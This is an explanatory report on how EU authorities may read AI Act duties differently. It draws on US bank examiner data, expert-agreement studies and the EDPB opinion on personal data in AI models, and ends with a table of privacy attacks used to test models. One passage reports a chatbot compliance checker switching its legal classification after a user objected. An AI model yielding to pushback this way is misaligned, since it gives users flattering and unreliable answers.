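# How AI supervisors reconcile conflicting readings of the same obligation

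## Who supervises AI risk duties and what counts as a conflicting reading

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages across the 27 member states. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk when its use brings it under duties such as risk management, testing and documentation. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters and software that scores loan applicants.

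One of these duties is to identify the reasonably foreseeable risks that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to test the system for them. Suppose a small company sells a CV sorter in two member states. In its manual, the company instructs recruiters to treat the score as one consideration among several. It has tested the scores for bias against women, found little, and documented the results. The authority in one country accepts this. The authority in the other replies that busy recruiters will foreseeably reject everybody below some cut-off without opening the CV, so the company should have tested who ends up below it. A small average gap between two groups can become a large one at the extremes. The company has now met the duty in one country and breached it in the other with the same product and test report.

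A supervisor's *reading* is its view of what a legal duty requires in a given case. *Divergence* means that supervisors hold different readings of the same legal text. A *reconciliation procedure* is any set process by which they settle on one reading or agree whose reading counts.

### The authorities and their powers

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products once they are on the market, do most of the supervising. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor AI systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone may complain to them. The law firm CMS explains in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that an authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and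 has already found the documents and data insufficient. A country with several authorities names one as its single point of contact.

Other bodies work before a product goes on sale. A notifying authority vets, designates and monitors the organisations that assess AI systems, but does not assess any systems itself. An organisation that passes becomes a notified body, independent of the provider and usually private. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps a public guide to the Act, outside assessment applies only to some biometric systems and to AI in products, such as medical devices, whose own legislation already requires an outside check. The CV sorter would not go to a notified body, because its provider does the assessment. Notified bodies also interpret the obligations when they decide whether a provider's tests suffice, often years before a market surveillance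 authority examines the same file.

Fundamental rights bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, have a narrower role under the Act. They can obtain the documentation that providers must keep. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a July 2025 survey of national plans, notes that they can also ask a market surveillance authority to run tests for possible infringements. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments known as the AI Omnibus, their requests for documents under the Act go through the market surveillance authority. They keep any powers they have under other laws.

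At EU level, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. It also has sole charge of some AI systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

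The AI Board has one representative from each member state. Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), describes the Board's tasks as advisory and coordinating. The Board has a standing subgroup where market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities exchange information, and another for matters concerning notified bodies. It can tell a national authority that its reading differs from everyone else's, but it cannot overrule that authority.

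### Counts and designations

Estimates of how many authorities will apply the Act differ by a factor of almost thirty. CMS gives the higher figure, about 2,000 market surveillance authorities, plus 208 fundamental rights bodies, "each one with a possible different interpretation". The firm included the authorities for 38 categories of ordinary products, from toys to pyrotechnics, reasoning that each becomes an AI supervisor once its products contain AI. The list includes the Hellenic Recycling Agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The count is an upper limit, because many of these bodies may never handle a high-risk AI system.

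*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 72 bodies with a specific role under the Act across 30 countries (the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as of 1 September 2026. They include 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities, and some bodies hold more than one role. The total looks low as a count of everyone who will interpret the Act, since the Future of Life Institute lists 15 market surveillance authorities for Ireland alone. The actual number of interpreters is probably in the hundreds at most.

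Two thirds of the countries in the survey by Cabas Arráiz spread supervision over existing sectoral authorities. Finland, for instance, uses its energy, transport and medicines agencies, while Cyprus gives all supervision to its Commissioner of Communications. Where supervision is divided, two agencies can read the same article differently even within one country.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026, by Marcelin's count, the European Commission's list of single points of contact was filled in for 8 of the 27 member states, with three of those marked as awaiting final national adoption. The list somewhat understated progress, because Finland and Hungary had designated authorities in national law but their entries were still blank. The Future of Life Institute looked at national law instead, and on 17 June 2026 found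 that 9 member states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, 12 had partly done so, and 6 had designated neither.

Since that count, Germany's implementing law has taken effect, on 29 July 2026, and given the federal network regulator the central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). That should bring the nine to at least ten. The Institute counts Denmark among the nine, citing a Danish statute in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not named a national supervisor. Perhaps the statute covers only part of the Act. Either way, a tally of designations is a rough guide to who can take a case.

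### Duties in force and duties postponed

The AI Omnibus also moved the dates from which duties apply. Most high-risk duties had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Duty | Applies from | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | National authorities; AI Office for some systems |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office only |
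| Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-made content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by systems already on sale | National authorities; AI Office for some systems |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | National authorities; AI Office for some systems |
| High-risk systems classed by use, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Mostly national authorities |
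| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Almost entirely national authorities |

In the recitals, the European Union's lawmakers blamed the delay on the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. They added that timely standards and guidance reduce the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application", so the postponement is partly an attempt to prevent conflicting readings. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold before the duties begin is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because of this exemption, supervisors who start looking for high-risk cases in December 2027 may not find many.

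The risk duties on general-purpose models in the table already apply, and the Commission is using its powers. In November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But these duties have a single supervisor, so supervisors cannot disagree about them. The high-risk duties will have many supervisors but do not yet apply, so conflicts over them are mostly still to come. Evidence on how supervisors settle such conflicts therefore has to come from older regimes, chiefly data protection, banking and medical devices.

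The new ban on intimate images is a partial exception. A provider that never intended its image generator to produce such material still breaks the ban if that output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. National authorities will usually supervise an app that a small firm builds on somebody else's model. They now have a foreseeability test to apply, a year before the one for high-risk systems, but it is too new for there to be any record of disagreements.

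### Divergence and its look-alikes

Much friction between supervisors is not divergence. Recital 4 of the European Union's amending regulation warns against "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", and each of the three needs a different remedy.

Overlap arises when different statutes apply to one product. To test its CV sorter for bias, the company may need data on applicants' ethnicity. A data protection authority might object under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that the company collected too much of this data, while the market surveillance authority objects under the AI Act that the bias test was too thin. The company faces pressure from both, but each authority may be reading its own law correctly, in which case no procedure for reconciling readings would help. Divergence arises when the authorities disagree about the same provision, such as the AI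 Act's rule that a provider may use such sensitive data for bias detection only where strictly necessary.

Authorities can also seem to disagree about an obligation when they are applying it to different facts. One may have examined the version of the CV sorter first sold in 2026, which the transitional rule protects, and another a redesigned version from 2028. Opposite results would then both be right. The facts may also differ because recruiters in one country use the cut-off while those in the other read every CV.

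Authorities also differ in how actively they enforce. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. That is plausible given the state of the designations, but an authority that has never opened a case on an obligation has no reading of it that could conflict with another's. Uneven enforcement can even hide conflicting readings, because a disagreement between two authorities goes unnoticed when only one of them is enforcing the obligation.

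As a workable test, two authorities read an article differently if they would require different things of the provider even with the same file and enough staff to study both the file and the article.

Their disagreements then fall into four categories. One is *scope*, meaning whom or what the duty covers. Under the amended Act, an AI component that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, one authority could class software that sends lift cars to the right floors to shorten waiting times as performance optimisation, while another could class it as a safety component because sending a car off at the wrong moment could endanger passengers.

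*Threshold* concerns how much the duty demands of those it covers, such as how unlikely a risk must be before a provider may ignore it, or how much bias may remain after correction. The two authorities in the CV case disagree about a threshold: how much a provider must foresee about recruiters' habits.

They could agree on that and still disagree about evidence. One might accept the company's own tests on old applications, while the other insists on a trial with working recruiters. Lawmakers can sometimes prevent this kind of disagreement. The European Union's 2026 amendments provide for a simplified documentation form for smaller companies and oblige notified bodies to accept it, which settles the format but not how good the tests described in the form must be.

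*Remedy* concerns what the provider must do once the authorities agree on a breach. One authority might accept a clearer warning in the manual, while another wants the system off the market until the company has retrained it. This kind of disagreement can be hard to distinguish from a difference in enforcement effort. It counts as a conflicting reading if the first authority thinks a warning satisfies the duty, but not if it would have preferred a withdrawal and lacks the staff to enforce one.

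### Judging a reconciliation procedure

Four measures help in judging whether a reconciliation procedure works. The most basic is the share of disagreements it handles, which is also the hardest to know because authorities rarely publish those they drop or settle by telephone. A short list of cases may mean that supervisors agree, or that the procedure is too much trouble to use. Disputes about scope may also be more likely to enter a procedure than disputes about evidence, which tend to stay inside a single inspection file.

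The time taken to reconcile the two readings runs from when one supervisor learns of the other's reading to when the provider knows which one to follow. For AI, it is natural to compare this time with the life of the product, because a ruling that takes two years may concern a version that is no longer sold.

Finality depends on whether the result binds the supervisors who disagreed and whether any of them or the company can reopen it in court. A quick opinion that an authority may ignore scores well on time but poorly on finality.

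The last criterion is whether later cases follow the result. A procedure can settle a dispute about one company's CV sorter and still leave the next provider, whose product differs slightly, unsure what to test. To check this, an outsider would have to trace what the same authorities later required in similar cases, but published decisions often don't describe the tests in enough detail.

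## Why supervisors read the same duty differently

The words "reasonably foreseeable" leave open how much a provider must know about a recruiter who has one afternoon to review two hundred applications, so the two authorities in the CV case reached different readings without either being mistaken. Each authority has to fill that gap with something from outside the text, such as its own mandate, its staff's expertise, its government's wishes or, if one exists, a technical standard.

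### Open wording and missing standards

Lawmakers deliberately use words like "appropriate" and "state of the art", because a statute that named particular tests would soon be out of date. That leaves someone else to choose the tests. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *MARLA*, their proposal for how regulators could learn from assessments of AI systems. They argue that engineers have many metrics for bias, accuracy and robustness but often no agreement on what score counts as compliance in a given setting.

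Suppose the CV sorter shortlists 100 of 1,000 men and 80 of 1,000 women. One authority might subtract the rates, get two percentage points and call the gap small, while another might divide them, get 0.8 and call the gap large. The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases, but it prescribes neither calculation. Authorities may also disagree about which date "state of the art" refers to. If a better robustness test appears a year after a product goes on sale, one authority may judge the product by the old test and another by the new one.

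Harmonised standards should close much of this gap. These technical standards are voluntary, but when a provider follows one, authorities presume that the provider meets the matching legal requirement. Both authorities in the CV case would then start from the same test. But the standards are late, as lawmakers acknowledged when they postponed the high-risk duties, and authorities have little past practice to rely on. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) contrasts the Act with EU medical device law, whose classification rules rest on decades of experience. Until the standards arrive, each authority needs its own test, which may be hard to change once inspectors have trained on it and companies have spent money to comply with it.

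A finished standard won't remove every disagreement either. It can specify how to calculate the gap between men and women, but a committee of engineers may well leave open how large a gap is tolerable, because that is closer to a political question.

Official guidance has made parts of the law clearer. When the German institute appliedAI classified 106 AI systems in 2023, it had only a draft of the law to work from, so its results are now mostly out of date. The European Commission has since issued guidelines on the definition of an AI system and on prohibited practices, and draft guidelines on high-risk classification with practical examples, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026). Such examples seem useful. Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems with an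 online tool, then had 67 more use it alone. Participants struggled most with legal definitions and questions of scope, and clear explanations and worked cases helped. However, the guidance mostly concerns which systems the Act covers and does less to settle how much testing is enough.

### Mandate, staff and national interest

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes the Act as combining product safety law and fundamental rights. Many of the authorities that apply it have experience with only one of these. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. To a bank supervisor, an accurate credit scorer is one that predicts defaults, since bad loans weaken the bank. An authority with an equality mandate would want to know whether the scorer predicts defaults as well for recent immigrants, who have short credit histories,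 as for everybody else. A scorer can pass one test and fail the other. Record-keeping could produce a similar split. A product safety inspector wants long logs to reconstruct an accident, while a privacy regulator may prefer short ones because they contain personal data.

How a supervisor reads a duty also depends on its staff. Buscemi and colleagues observe that an engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading the same article will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work. An authority with only lawyers might accept a bias report because it covers every heading in the Act, while one with engineers might run the CV sorter on made-up applications and see what happens below the cut-off. The difference becomes a conflict of readings when the authority without engineers adopts its practice as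 policy and tells providers that a complete report is enough.

Governments' desire to attract AI companies can also affect how supervisors read a duty. By August 2027 every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Ahern notes that countries moved early partly to attract AI businesses and partly to give their own a head start. An authority that both helps companies and inspects them has a reason to read a duty leniently, and companies have a reason to look for the most lenient reading, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. This is still a prediction based on incentives, since Ahern's June 2025 survey of national plans describes preparations, not results. The best evidence comes from banking, where supervisors in a bank's home and host countries face comparable incentives.

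### Bank examiners who took turns

It is usually hard to tell whether two supervisors differ or just supervise different companies. An authority that looks lenient may just have careful companies in its territory, or careless companies may have moved there because it is lenient. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; journal version 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found a way around this problem in American banking.

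A state-chartered US bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it hasn't. To cut red tape, Congress passed a law in 1994 that let a state examination take the place of a federal one. After that, state and federal examiners took turns at most healthy banks, visiting every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Each visit ends with a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble) that covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge.

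The same bank therefore receives grades on the same scale from two supervisors, and the calendar decides which of them comes next. The economists compared the grades with a regression:

rating = β × federal + bank effect + quarter effect + error

Here *federal* is 1 when a federal agency led the examination and 0 when the state did. The bank effect controls for a bank's permanent strengths and weaknesses, and the quarter effect controls for nationwide booms and slumps, so β measures the difference that the examiner makes. Across 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations from 1996 to 2010, β was 0.095 rating points, with a standard error of 0.011.

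A gap of 0.095 on a five-point scale matters because ratings seldom change. It is about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time, and roughly equivalent to one bank in ten receiving a grade one notch worse because its examiner was federal rather than state. The gap was widest for management (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057). This pattern is consistent with the idea that open criteria let a supervisor's other motives influence the rating.

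Changes in ratings tilted the same way.

| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Federal examiners made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners, less than the "almost twice as frequently" stated in the paper's abstract. The ratio was higher, at 2.7, among banks that alternated between state examiners and the Federal Reserve. Because state examiners made more of the upgrades, the average bank's rating worsened after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one.

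Banks reported more bad loans, slightly more capital and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge, but their lending grew no more slowly. The effects were small, at 3 to 5% of a standard deviation for each extra quarter of federal oversight. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

The economists found that concern about the local economy was the best-supported explanation for the state examiners' milder ratings. Where a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider. A one-standard-deviation fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. Skills also mattered, as states that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank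 made no detectable difference, which is a reason to be cautious about judging AI authorities by headcount.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that banks had corrupted or captured their state supervisors. Leniency was not correlated with convictions of public officials, and examiners in lenient states were less likely than others to leave for jobs in finance. This finding is less certain because an earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) counted regulatory capture among the explanations, and the later measures are rough. State examiners were about 30% more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay higher fees, but they also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result fits every explanation.

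Leniency was associated with worse outcomes. In states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider. Banks in lenient states had repaid less of the bailout money from the 2008 crisis, and the FDIC sold the assets of troubled banks there at steeper discounts. Banks whose federal ratings had been much harsher than their state ratings were more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5, and a past gap one standard deviation wider went with a 40% higher likelihood. The economists concede that these are correlations, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

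CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected to the first draft on the grounds that the examinations were never independent. It wrote that state and federal examiners share their findings and often meet the bank's managers together, especially before a downgrade. But such contact would probably bring the two sets of ratings closer. If so, the examiners' own views differed by more than 0.095. CSBS had a stronger argument against the assumption that the harsher rating must be right. A gap between two examiners' ratings does not show which examiner erred, and the later failures suggest an answer but do not prove it.

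### How far experts agree on the AI Act

Nobody can run the same comparison for high-risk AI because the duties don't apply yet. Researchers have instead given several people the same material and measured how much they agree.

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, came closest to a supervisor's actual task. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, from job hiring to emergency dispatch, and steered about two thirds of them towards breaking the Act. Three people with legal training then scored each excerpt against one article, from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha:

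α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the experts all give each document the same score. It is 0 if scores for the same document differ as much as scores drawn at random from all the documents, and negative if they differ more. Here alpha was 0.651, so the experts disagreed about a third as much as they would have by chance. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

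Two people account for a good part of the disagreement. One scored about 0.9 points low on average and another 0.6 points high, and without them alpha rises to 0.786. The bank examiners showed a similar pattern. Some of the apparent dispute over what an article means may be a steady difference in strictness, which is a disagreement about thresholds. This also helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model, came within a point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The scores seem to vary around a shared reading more than they divide into competing ones.

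The exceptions included the articles on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where average disagreement was greatest. The largest single disagreement was over a credit scorer's risk management documentation, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. With scores like these from three authorities, a provider would be in serious trouble with only one of them.

Real authorities might agree more than the scorers did, because some of the scorers were law students and each worked from a short excerpt. They might also agree less, because planted failures are probably easier to spot than the weaknesses in a file that a provider's lawyers have polished.

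Agreement also depends on the kind of duty. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the Act's high-risk requirements into three classes and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69, meaning they achieved 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If the three classes were equally common, the raters would have agreed about 79% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI. Authorities should likewise find it easier to agree that a test report exists than that the test covered the right risks.

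Agreement can also vary from one product to the next. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five called a tool that ranks CVs high-risk. The other system marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them, which might make it a biometric system. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one could not tell. The researchers had picked this system because its status was contestable, and the experts were not lawyers, so the split is weak evidence of how often authorities would disagree. Two of the experts complained that the documentation alone did not support the rule on biometric categorisation, so missing facts were part of the problem.

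The same study shows how alpha can mislead. The experts also scored 37 software requirements that an AI tool had derived from the Act. On correctness, 91% of the pairs of experts agreed on whether a requirement passed, yet alpha was −0.13. Nearly every score was a 4 or a 5, so chance alone would produce very little disagreement, and the consistent gap between generous and strict scorers exceeded that amount. Alpha can therefore be low even when all the experts think the work is good. The AIReg-Bench result is easier to interpret because its scores cover the whole scale.

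Small companies often have no expert to ask and turn to free online compliance checkers, one of which drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues examined 12 of these tools and ran six scenarios, including a CV sorter, through the eight that use questionnaires. They found conflicting readings of the Act in the tools' questions. One tool treats any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, while another limits the question to remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to the Act's ban. A private company that recognises visitors' faces at its entrance could therefore get opposite answers from the two tools. The researchers did not calculate how often the tools agreed or establish a legally correct answer for every output.

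A chatbot checker was even less stable. Given the same prompt, it classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In one conversation, it also switched from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Ten of the 12 tools cover prohibited practices and high-risk classification, but only four or five cover each article on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. Most therefore don't cover the articles where disagreements about thresholds and evidence begin.

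### Whether divergence can be useful

CSBS regards the tension between state and federal supervisors as productive and intended. State examiners know local conditions, federal examiners see national trends, and each can correct the other's excesses. Another argument for letting supervisors differ on AI is that nobody yet knows which bias tests best predict harm, so a single early answer for 27 member states could be wrong everywhere at once. Buscemi and colleagues decline to prescribe tests partly because they fear standardising too early. They would rather record how assessors handled thresholds in different uses and base standards on that record.

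Agarwal and colleagues tested two versions of the argument on banks. In the first, state examiners handle routine checks between federal examinations, as a nurse does between a doctor's visits. In the second, the two examiners play good cop and bad cop, and banks confide more in the milder one. The first version fits the evidence badly. An examiner in the nurse's role would not keep reversing federal ratings, yet state examiners tended to upgrade banks that federal examiners had downgraded. They were also mildest when the local economy was weak and a thorough examination mattered most.

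The other theory, that a strict and a lenient supervisor together draw more candour from banks, is only slightly better supported. Both supervisors oversaw each bank at the same time before they began taking turns, so any extra candour should have been available then too. Once they took turns, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. This comparison assumes that the stricter supervisor used to prevail when both were involved, which is plausible, but the economists could not observe it.

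But one of their results supports the other side. The past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings predicted trouble even after the economists accounted for its average rating, so the disagreement contained information that the average did not. Under the rotation, the next examiner simply issued a new rating. If a wide gap had automatically triggered a further examination, supervisors might have caught some failing banks sooner.

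The AI Act makes even that kind of signal hard to get. The banks' two supervisors graded the same institution on the same scale, year after year. A CV sorter might come before only one authority, and the authorities have no common scale for grading it. Experiments with rules have the same problem. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of a decade of financial sandboxes that found limited evidence of any benefit beyond the participating companies. They argue that to learn from such trials, regulators must set objectives beforehand, keep the negative results and report in comparable forms. If two authorities use different bias tests, the difference serves as an experiment only if someone later checks which test let more harmful systems through.

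Differences between supervisors cause problems whether or not anyone compares their decisions. Banks worked to look good to the stricter examiner, and states with milder examiners attracted more new banks. AI providers may repeat tests or drop a market, and job applicants in one country may lack a protection that applicants in a neighbouring country have. As a compromise, Ahern proposes keeping national sandboxes but having the Commission and the AI Board set common rules for them. That seems right for disagreements about evidence, where experience can eventually show which authority had the better test. Waiting is harder to defend when authorities disagree about scope. If one authority treats the software that dispatches lift cars as a safety component and another does not, years of applying both readings will not show what the lawmakers meant.

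## Advisory opinions and the question whether an AI model contains personal data

Data protection authorities in the European Union have already disagreed about whether the GDPR applies to a trained AI model at all. They put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, and it issued an opinion.

Suppose the company that sells the CV sorter builds it on a language model and trains that model further on 50,000 old job applications. If the finished model contains personal data, the GDPR applies even to storing it on a server. The company needs a legal basis for that, and a former applicant can ask the company to show, correct or delete their data in the model. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR still covers the training and whatever goes into and comes out of the CV sorter, but not the model itself.

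### How the opinion procedure works

Article 64 of the GDPR makes some opinions compulsory. According to the EDPB's *Consistency Findings*, an authority must submit drafts of certain decisions with cross-border effects and receive an opinion before adopting them. Other opinions are voluntary. Any national authority, the EDPB's chair or the European Commission can request one on a matter that is of general application or affects more than one member state, but companies and citizens cannot.

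A voluntary request must give reasons. The EDPB checks that the request is admissible and has to answer unless it has already issued an opinion on the same matter. Once the chair and the requesting authority agree that the file is complete, the members have eight weeks to adopt an opinion by simple majority. The chair can add six weeks if the subject is complex.

On 4 September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB for what became *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), saying that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models. The file was complete on 13 September, the chair granted a six-week extension, and the members adopted the Opinion on 17 December, three days before the deadline. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), written by two members of the EDPB's secretariat, lists the drawbacks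 of this procedure: the request determines the scope, the deadline makes it hard to consult the public, and the public cannot comment afterwards because the text is final.

An opinion does not bind anyone directly, but authorities must take "utmost account" of it when they decide cases. If one of them does not follow it, another authority concerned or the Commission can ask the EDPB for a binding decision under Article 65. After a compulsory opinion, the authority has two weeks to tell the chair whether it will change its draft, so a refusal is known quickly. A voluntary opinion on a general question has no draft attached, so the other authorities may not learn that one of them reads the law differently until it decides a case, perhaps years later.

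### The case that models hold no personal data

Denmark's authority was the first to take a position, writing in guidance from October 2023 that an AI model is, as a clear starting point, not personal data but the result of processing it. It compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregates. In January 2024 it applied this view to a language model that the municipality of Sønderborg wanted to publish. The model finds names and other details in case files so that staff can withhold them when they release documents. Developers had trained it on text from municipal websites, including employees' names and phone numbers. The authority saw no obstacle to publication.

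Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo by the Danish government's legal adviser, reproduces the authority's reasoning. The authority knew that attackers can sometimes identify people from a model, but held that this risk does not make the model personal data. A successful attack may still be a personal data breach that the municipality would have to deal with. This position is slightly uncomfortable because it raises the question of where the personal data was before an attacker extracted it from the model.

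Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, tried to answer whether a language model contains personal data in a July 2024 paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. Its technical half explains how language models handle text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and turns each into a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes four tokens: "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of parameters that capture how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. The authority argued that the model doesn't contain the name itself, only a tendency for "ller" to follow " Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for effort). It also argued that the model isn't an encrypted copy of its training text, because no key restores the original.

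The HmbBfDI's legal argument depends on the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has applied the definition to IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, among others. The HmbBfDI argues that each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, whereas a token or a statistical link between tokens does not. It concluded that the information in a model doesn't meet this first part of the definition, so it doesn't matter what means anyone has to identify people from it.

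This argument seems too broad, because it would also exclude ordinary text files. A text file consists of letters, none of which relates to Mia Müller, yet a file with her name and address is plainly personal data. The relevant test is whether the arrangement of the parts preserves information about her. Hamburg argues more convincingly that a file returns the same text every time, while a model mostly composes new text. But this is a difference of degree, and the argument fails for passages that a model has memorized.

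The HmbBfDI made a second argument about those passages. Under the Court's case law, identification counts only if it uses lawful means and does not take disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI wrote that extracting training data takes expertise, time and usually access to the training data to confirm a match, since a model can also produce a correct-looking detail by chance. One research team had reported an attack that cost $200. The HmbBfDI replied that this sum paid for 25 million queries, but not for the experts or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Deliberately breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. This argument is more persuasive than the one about tokens, but it depends on how much money and effort attacks take, which can change.

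On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and an organisation that uses a model does not act unlawfully just because the developer trained it unlawfully. In October 2024 another German authority, in Baden-Württemberg, disagreed, taking the view that numbers used to code data can identify a person. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, it concluded that providers must assess whether third parties can obtain personal data as output.

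### The EDPB's answer

Ireland first asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the EDPB said no. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and it can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one trained on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. Whether other models are anonymous depends on the case.

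A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that somebody will extract their personal data directly from the model, and also insignificantly likely that somebody will obtain it, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model. Supervisors should assess both likelihoods by considering all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use. They should take into account the cost and time involved, the technology available and how it is developing.

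The EDPB therefore rejected Hamburg's first argument and made its second depend on evidence. It agreed that only means reasonably likely to be used count, but it required the developer to show that extraction is too difficult. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures against identification work, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

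The EDPB was less strict about unlawfully trained models. If the developer anonymised the model afterwards, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data and another organisation uses it, that organisation should have checked how the developer trained it, as thoroughly as the risk warrants. Under Hamburg's original view, the organisation would not have needed to check.

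### What each reading makes a developer test

Under Hamburg's reading, the company with the CV sorter would test what the finished product outputs. It would check whether a recruiter can get the system to reveal details of an earlier applicant, whether the filters catch those details, and whether the company can block an applicant's name in outputs if that person objects. The HmbBfDI still recommended measures against extraction, but it had no reason to ask for tests of the bare model.

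The EDPB's reading adds those tests. Supervisors should consider how well a model resists several kinds of attack, and a good result is evidence only about the attacks the developer tried. An annex to the French authority CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026) explains most of these attacks. Against the CV model, they would look roughly like this.

| Test | What the tester does | What success could reveal |
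|---|---|---|
| Regurgitation | Prompts the model and looks for training text in its answers | A passage from somebody's application |
| Membership inference | Checks whether the model is unusually confident about a known record | That a particular person applied |
| Attribute inference | Tries different values for a missing detail and compares the model's reactions | An applicant's former salary |
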